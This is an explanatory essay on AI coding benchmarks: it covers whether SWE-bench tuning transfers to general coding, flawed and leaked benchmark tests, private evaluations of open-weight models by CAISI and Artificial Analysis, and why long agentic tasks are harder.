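Researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested whether models tuned for SWE-bench had become better at coding in general (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). They chose Django for their tests because it makes up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. If tuning improves coding beyond the benchmark's own tasks, the gains should show up in Django.

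They took 359 methods from one version of Django. A method is a named piece of a program that does one job, and half of these were no longer than four lines. From them, the researchers made three tasks:

- **Generation:** the model writes a missing method from a description and the rest of the file.
- **Completion:** the model sees the first half of a method, without a description, and writes the second half.
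- **Repair:** the model sees a file with one broken method and the error messages from the failed tests, and has to find and correct the method.

Django's own tests decide whether the answer works. The model gives a single reply, without a scaffold.

The more distant test was LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest puzzles with no surrounding project to understand. Its makers keep adding dated puzzles, so testers can leave out any that may have been in a model's training data. Shibaev and colleagues used 341 puzzles added after 1 October 2024.

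The tests covered seven publicly released models. Six were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that developers had trained to imitate successful runs. The seventh, DeepSWE-Preview, was a version of Qwen3-32B trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores in percent, with each starting model above the versions built on it.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
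|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B** | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 13.9 | 25.8 |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| R2EGym-32B | 34.4 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 40.7 | 29.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-7B** | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| R2EGym-7B | 19.0 | 54.9 | 41.2 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
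| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 15.2 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |

Every tuned model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. On four other tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10, and no model improved on all four. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, even though it looks like the closest of the four to the SWE-bench task. OpenHands LM 32B, for example, rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on repair.

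Wang warned in *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B* that the model might do less well on more varied software tasks than on GitHub issues.

### Luck and unusable answers

Each score on the four outside tests comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For two models that each solve about half of the 359 methods, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 359), or about 3.7 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because this formula treats the two results as independent and both models attempted the same methods. By this rough estimate, none of the ten gains is at least two standard errors, but seven of the 18 losses are. Only three models had losses that large, and SWE-agent-LM-7B had four of the seven.

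Some of the largest losses came from answers that the test program couldn't use. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags it had learned to use in a scaffold. Because of formatting problems like this, 113 methods that the starting model had written correctly failed to run. OpenHands LM also sometimes didn't follow the required format. Across all seven models, Shibaev and colleagues attribute 47.2% of the newly failed Django answers to formatting, including wrong indentation, and the rest to mistakes in the code itself.

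The other five models gained an average of 26 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost an average of only 1.6 on the Django tasks. So the study is better evidence that this training fails to transfer than that it does serious harm.

### Learning to work in a scaffold

The untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored only 7.0% on SWE-bench, but it wrote 64.1% of the missing Django methods correctly. Part of its trouble on SWE-bench was with the scaffold. Pan and colleagues found that it repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of the problems. A model stuck in such a loop may never write a patch.

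An experiment in the appendix of the JetBrains study separates the two abilities. Models did the generation task inside a scaffold called SWE-agent, where they had to open the file themselves and finish within ten steps. These are the percentages of methods they generated correctly.

| Model | In the scaffold | In a single reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5 | 5.9 |
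| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6 | 66.6 |

Tuning raised the larger model's score by 31 points in the scaffold and 2.5 points outside it, on the same methods. The 31-point gain is close to the model's 33-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. The model could already write the code, so tuning evidently taught it mostly how to work in a scaffold. The smaller tuned model had also lost less of its programming ability than its single-reply score suggests.

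With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, so its main problem had been running out of steps. The untuned model didn't get 75 steps, and some of the gap between the two might have closed if it had.

A model needs to be able to work in a scaffold to repair software. The three Django tasks don't test that ability, so they can't show whether it would carry over to other agentic tasks or an unfamiliar scaffold, but they show that a 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is no reason to expect the same model to write better code in an ordinary reply.

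Some of each SWE-bench gain may also come from a change of scaffold or evaluation procedure. The 7.0% was measured in OpenHands, while Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) lists SWE-agent-LM-32B's 40.2% as measured in SWE-agent and R2EGym-32B's 34.4% as measured in R2E-Gym's own scaffold. OpenHands LM's 37.2% came from what Wang calls an "iterative evaluation protocol".

### Tuning for one Django task

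Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models themselves, on each Django task separately, with 3,180 examples from other parts of the project. They used no scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain these results. All six resulting models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they had trained on. On other tasks, scores fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons and rose in 5.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on repair raised its repair score from 17.8% to 41.0% but barely changed its scores on completion (51.0% to 51.3%) and LiveCodeBench (15.2% to 15.0%). Training the 32-billion-parameter model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8. At both sizes, the models trained on repair also improved at generation, by 2.8 and 5.0 points, although neither gain is clearly larger than chance.

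These models learned by imitating short answers, one of the less successful ways to train on mathematics in the previous section. The researchers used ordinary settings and did not try to find the best ones, so their result is a fair guide to what a team would get from a standard recipe but weaker evidence of what narrow training could achieve.

### Reinforcement and larger models

DeepSWE-Preview is the only one of the seven with more gains than losses. Together AI trained it by reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 problems from R2E-Gym. Its better record fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. But two of its three gains are only one and three methods out of 359. It also started from a different model, Qwen3-32B, which already scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified and so had less to learn about scaffolds. Together AI also trained versions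 of Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude's runs. Testing those on the Django tasks would help to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the starting model, but Shibaev and colleagues didn't include them.

Another experiment did compare the two methods on the same starting model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave the model an issue and the relevant files, asked for a patch, and rewarded it for how closely its text matched the patch that human programmers had merged. The model got better at repairing software and at five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained by imitation, starting from the same pull requests, got worse on average. This is good evidence that training on issues alone can build broader ability. Practising reasoning to an answer in a single reply,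 with no scaffold, may have helped, because most of the other benchmarks work the same way.

The seven models in the JetBrains study are also small and no longer among the best of their size. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that has since been updated, lists two models from spring 2026 with about 30 billion parameters each that score 60.2% and 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

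Results on a much larger model look better. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the model's work passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. Passing 3 of 12 checks scored 0.25, while passing all 12 but breaking one existing feature scored zero. Partial credit matters on hard tasks because a model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts 43% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward then gives every attempt the same score, and the model learns nothing from them.

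The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Four came out after the researchers had collected their training tasks, so they were held-out tests. Two of the six used scaffolds that the model had not trained in. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks run in one of those scaffolds, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where building a whole system can take hours, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

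Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned to finish its work properly. In one example, the untrained model built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put both in the specified place. This habit would plausibly help with many kinds of projects. But each trained score comes from a single run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The six benchmarks all test agentic coding, so the result is compatible with the JetBrains study. Practice in one scaffold may help in another but do little for code written in a single reply.

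Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent generations of frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading companies, have improved across many coding tasks. They consider the wide range of benchmarks that companies report for these models stronger evidence of real gains than a research team's single score. Their own Django results support this, since GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Progress was less even for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 27 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on completion but 7 points lower on repair.

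### Patches that pass the tests

Even for repairing software, a SWE-bench score measures something narrower than success at the job, because in real projects a maintainer has to accept the patch. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, compared passing the benchmark with meeting maintainers' standards. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, not including Django, to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

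Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so they also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted 68% of these, although all of them had been merged. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower than their scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

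Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem, so the tests had missed a real fault.

METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the automatic tests determined success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

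METR's finding implies that a model that passes 60% of the tests would not, on its own, resolve 60% of a project's issues to its maintainers' satisfaction. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

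### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark it helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that were missing from the issue. In one case, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features that the issue did not describe.

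That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

METR had found that the tests were too lenient, and it found very few cases where they rejected a good patch. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding of unfair tests, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where such tests are most likely to turn up.

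The other problem was leaked answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce some of the human fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's ID alone. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores.

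Neither defect explains the gains of the seven tuned models, because the starting models were scored with the same faulty tests and could equally have had the answers in their pretraining data. The defects do make it harder to compare frontier models, whose scores are close and whose training data are secret.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were also broken. If so, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, so passing them is poor evidence of a working solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced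 programmers write specifically to test models.

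## DeepSeek V4 and other open-weight models on public and private tests

PortBench is roughly the kind of benchmark OpenAI called for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, built it and keeps its tasks private. The model receives a working command-line program in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. The model's score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

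In April 2026, CAISI used PortBench and eight other benchmarks to evaluate V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Customers can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through online services.

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro scored about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The individual scores only partly fit the obvious explanation, narrow fitting, in which DeepSeek had prepared its model for the public benchmarks and little of that preparation carried over to private ones.

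### The nine benchmarks

The scores are percentages, and the last row gives CAISI's overall rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
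| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
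| **Rating** | | | **1,260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 34 behind on PortBench, although both involve working on existing software. It was 6 points behind on GPQA Diamond and 33 behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. CAISI describes PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as held-out and uncontaminated, so these two comparisons are the main evidence for narrow fitting. However, the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are semi-private, which means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen them.

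But a public test can also produce a wide gap. The widest in the table, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the exercises, but an error in that estimate is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

DeepSeek's report left out the three tests with the widest gaps. DeepSeek could hardly have included PortBench, but it chose which public results to publish. CAISI, by contrast, committed to a set of benchmarks in advance. Some of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures may therefore come from selective reporting rather than narrow fitting.

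### How CAISI calculates the rating

The rating comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In the version CAISI uses, each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If capability equals difficulty, p is 50%. CAISI fits the values of θ and δ that best match the observed successes and failures, giving equal weight to each subject area and to each benchmark within it. PortBench results are not always a clear success or failure, because a rewritten program can pass some of its test cases and fail others.

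The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), which equals e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, 400 points equal a tenfold difference in odds. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should have odds of 14 to 1, which is a success rate of 93%.

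The same advantage produces a smaller gap in percentage points when both models score close to 100%. If DeepSeek solves 10% of tasks at some level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 61%, a gap of 51 points. If DeepSeek solves 90%, GPT-5.5 should solve about 99%, a gap of 9 points. All four models scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 on that test amounts to one problem.

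Converting the scores into odds removes some of this compression. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 2.7 times DeepSeek's on GPQA Diamond and 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2, a much smaller contrast than the gaps of 6 and 33 points. The contrast between the software tests shrinks less, with odds 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench.

These ratios are well below 14 partly because each benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, which can make a large difference in capability look small in the average score. Suppose DeepSeek solves half the tasks in a benchmark 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. With a 14-fold advantage on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy half but only 12% of the hard half, for an average of 56%.

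SWE-bench Verified may be such a benchmark, because roughly a sixth of its problems have faulty tests. If neither model passed any of those problems, GPT-5.5 solved about 97% of the rest and DeepSeek 89%. The ratio of their odds then rises from 1.5 to about 4, close to PortBench's 4.5. This correction is probably too large, since later models have scored higher than it would allow, but it shows how much of the difference between the models' gaps on the two benchmarks could come from SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests.

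The overall rating can't reveal narrow fitting. When every model attempts the same tasks, this version of the theory bases a model's rating on the weighted number of tasks it solves, regardless of which ones. A model that does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones can therefore get the same rating as a model that does moderately well on both.

### Closed models with the same pattern

The drop from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench is not good evidence that DeepSeek was narrowly fitted, because other models show it too. Opus 4.6 was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 18 behind on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI, had almost the same scores as DeepSeek on both benchmarks, as well as on security and FrontierScience.

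The scores of these two closed models allow a rough prediction of DeepSeek's PortBench score. Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified and 19 points higher on PortBench. On a straight line between them, a model with 74% on SWE-bench Verified would get about 44% on PortBench, which is what DeepSeek got. Two models are too few to make the line reliable, but DeepSeek's software scores don't seem to need a separate explanation. Differences between models may just be larger on PortBench.

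That doesn't rule out that DeepSeek tuned its models for SWE-bench, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have done the same. If every developer does this, comparing their models can't show how much any of them gained from it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports results for two closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose order changes between tests. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, by 87.1% to 81.0%, but lost to it on PortBench, by 60.7% to 78.0%. On PortBench, the report gives standard errors of 4.0 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, so the gap is about 3.6 times its standard error of about 4.8 points. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is about 2.6 times its standard error. Greater spread between models can't explain the reversal, because it would leave them in the same order. Anthropic may have trained harder on repairing software, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually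 good at rewriting programs.

Comparing DeepSeek with Opus 4.6 across all nine tests gives better evidence that DeepSeek's abilities are uneven. DeepSeek matched or slightly beat Opus on mathematics and FrontierScience, but trailed it by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, 16 on PortBench and 14 on security. The mathematics scores might be similar because both models were close to 100%, but this can't explain the FrontierScience result, where both were well below it. DeepSeek probably put relatively more of its training into mathematics and science questions. GPT-5.4 mini would have been a useful comparison on ARC-AGI-2, but technical problems spoiled its run.

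An earlier evaluation found similar unevenness using only public tests. In late 2025, CAISI compared GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, against GPT-5's 89.8%, and was slightly ahead on the SMT mathematics problems. But it trailed by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and scored only 40.0% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, against GPT-5's 73.5%. Kimi was competitive at answering questions but much weaker at tasks that required a series of actions, so the type of task seems to have mattered more than whether the test was private.

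### GLM-5.2 and the effect of dropping a test

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and rated its coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

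The straight line that predicted DeepSeek's score predicts about 48% for GLM-5.2 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 6 or 7 points lower, a gap of about one and a half standard errors, which is at most weak evidence of extra fitting to SWE-bench.

GLM-5.2's security results are evidence against a simple explanation based on fitting to published benchmarks. Z.ai reported no security scores, so it had less reason to prepare for such tests. Yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which is only four months older, a smaller lag than in overall capability.

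The two reports also show how much an estimated lag in months depends on which tests are included. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight, yet the two models scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks it lists for both. On the eighth, security, GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead. Some of the difference in lag may be real, but the GLM-5.2 report also left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in the DeepSeek evaluation, so under CAISI's weighting it apparently counted for a fifth of the rating.

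### Estimating the gap over many models

One comparison of open and closed models covers many releases to reduce the influence of any one model. It uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, the analysts counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

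They collected about 110 such lags. By the first half of 2026, the best open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around R1's release and then grew. So the public scores still seem to track real changes in capability, even if they make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

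The method measures a gap only after an open model has caught up. It estimates the age of the closed models that today's open models match, which may differ from the time open models will need to match today's best closed models.

The difference between the two groups is consistent with open-model developers having fitted their models to public tests, but the groups also contain different kinds of test. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning are private, for instance. Many of the older public scores came from the developers themselves, who may have chosen favourable settings. OpenAI also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its models reach thresholds early and so lengthened the apparent lag.

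Few benchmarks include every important model, so the analysts, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, had to judge whether a missing model would probably have reached a threshold first. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold by luck. Several of these problems would exaggerate the difference between public and private tests, so the true difference is probably smaller than the roughly four months the averages imply.

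Epoch AI gives a lower overall estimate of the gap. On its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as matching a leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of estimates made from randomly resampled benchmark scores.

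That rule is lenient because the uncertainty is wide enough for a model to count as having caught up even when its best estimate is lower. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3, while GPT-5.2 scored 153.7. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months, so the choice of rule could account for about half of the difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight.

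Epoch also says its estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work more aggressively to raise public scores. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, which the index leaves out. CAISI's figure also differs because it compares Chinese models with American ones rather than all open models with all closed ones.

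### Objections to private tests

Outsiders can't inspect a private test for faults. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read its problems, but nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench that way. CAISI has published only a short description of it and has promised a fuller one. A hidden test that rejects good answers could lower some models' scores for years without anyone noticing. A partial remedy is to publish sample questions as difficult as the private ones, as the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis does for its test of factual knowledge.

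Private tests may also be less private for closed models. CAISI ran DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it had to send the tasks to cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The reports contain no evidence that either company trained on the tasks. But repeated testing through cloud services could expose them, a risk that doesn't exist when the tester runs a model on its own hardware, and any resulting advantage would go to the closed models.

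Deliberate bias by CAISI seems an unlikely explanation for the larger gap on private tests. The concern is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a competitor in AI, and its main charts compare American models with Chinese ones. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, and it published findings that favour the Chinese models, such as that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The 17-benchmark comparison, which did not use CAISI's ratings, also found a larger gap on private tests. CAISI's choice of subject areas still affects its result.

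Poor hosting or settings could lower an open model's scores. Testers often run open models through outside companies, whose software may have subtle faults. CAISI instead ran the models itself with the developers' recommended settings, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a special prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt, so a less careful tester could have produced a gap that large by accident.

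Reproducing a GPQA Diamond score also can't rule out problems on longer tasks. CAISI limited each PortBench attempt to a million weighted tokens. It counted output tokens in full, distinct input tokens at 23% and total input tokens, including text the model rereads, at 2%. An attempt with 600,000 output tokens, a million distinct input tokens and eight million total input tokens would therefore use 990,000 weighted tokens. A model that needed much more output for the same task would reach the limit before finishing, even if its tokens were cheap. The limit makes the comparison consistent, but it may favour models that work concisely.

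### Kimi K3 and its successors

The official evaluation of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, covered only computer security, so it doesn't settle the question. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its overall security rating came from a single public benchmark, partly because of difficulties with hosting, and is weak evidence of general capability.

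The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) is a broader measure that averages several benchmarks. When Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, it scored 57 and ranked third, only three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. At the time, most of the index consisted of public tests.

Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, shortly after Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the index. On the old version, K3.1 Pro scored 55, two points above GPT-6 Astra, as 송 (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree. On the new version, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Artificial Analysis noted that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model had grown from 3 points to 12.

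Private testing doesn't fully explain this, because the two largest gaps were on public tests. The table compares K3.1 Pro with the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on four of the nine tests in the new index. The last column shows the difference in score multiplied by the test's weight in the index.

| Test | Access | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
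| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points but carry only a quarter of the weight. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many disciplines, and Terminal-Bench-Science has models carry out scientific research tasks through typed commands. Artificial Analysis added or revised five tests and removed three at the same time, so it changed the index's subjects and difficulty as well as how much of it is private.

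K3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of general command-line work. It scored 34% on the scientific version, which also requires working through typed commands, and this suggests that its strength is narrow. Weaker scientific knowledge could also explain the gap, and the model's low HLE-Diamond score is some evidence for that.

FrontierCode 2.0 is a particularly good held-out test because its maker, Cognition, launched it on the same day as the new index and keeps its tasks private. It requires a model to make changes to real software that a maintainer would accept. The scores of open and closed models overlap. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) lists K3.1 Pro at 25.5%, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights were already public, at 28%. Both open models were far behind Opus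 5.5, which scored 46%.

Measured in time, K3.1 Pro looks closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a separate Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress on one continuous scale. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, which was 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. The lag at release had been 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so the gap may have narrowed since the 17-benchmark comparison found it growing. But Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

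A lag like this can grow even if the open model doesn't change. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight model appearing. The best closed score had reached 368 by then, compared with K3.1 Pro's 337. When closed models improve quickly, a large difference in scores can correspond to a lag of only a few months.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They also say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the small benchmark gap between open and closed models around R1's release made open models look much more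 useful than they were.

Replacing old tests is therefore reasonable, but it makes the effect of secrecy hard to isolate. Comparing public and private questions of the same kind would be cleaner, and the revision of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, came fairly close to this. The company removed questions that were public or too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Models' scores on the test's combined measure of accuracy and invented answers fell by an average of only 2 points and a median of 0.6. Removing the easiest questions would have lowered scores anyway, so public exposure had apparently done little to inflate most models' scores on that test.

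## Why long tasks done by agents call on more abilities at once

In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 at answering questions but fell well behind on agentic tasks, in which a model acts and then uses the result to choose its next action, often many times over. A long agentic task usually requires several abilities, and a weakness in any of them can ruin the outcome. Training that improves only one ability should therefore help less with agentic tasks than with a benchmark that tests that ability alone.

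### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the monthly sales report for an online shop leaves out some orders, and the owner asks an agent to fix this without changing the report's layout. The agent has to notice and remember the restriction on layout, then search several hundred files it has never seen for the code that builds the report. Next it needs a plan, such as reproducing the fault with a small test before changing anything, and it has to use tools to write and run that test.

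The test shows that the missing orders all came in late on the last day of the month. The agent changes one line and the test passes, but a second report that uses the same code now counts some orders twice. The agent has to notice this, work out that its own change is the cause, and keep track of what it has already tried. It also has to judge when to stop, because stopping at the first passing test leaves the new fault in place, while continuing too long may lead it to rewrite code that worked.

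Benchmarks that allow only one reply remove most of these demands. In the Django repair task from the JetBrains study, the researchers gave the model the right file and the error messages, so it didn't have to search. It also couldn't test its fix.

A task's length in this sense depends on more than the amount of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could each do some of them. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

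### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a half. Setting p to the power H equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives:

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

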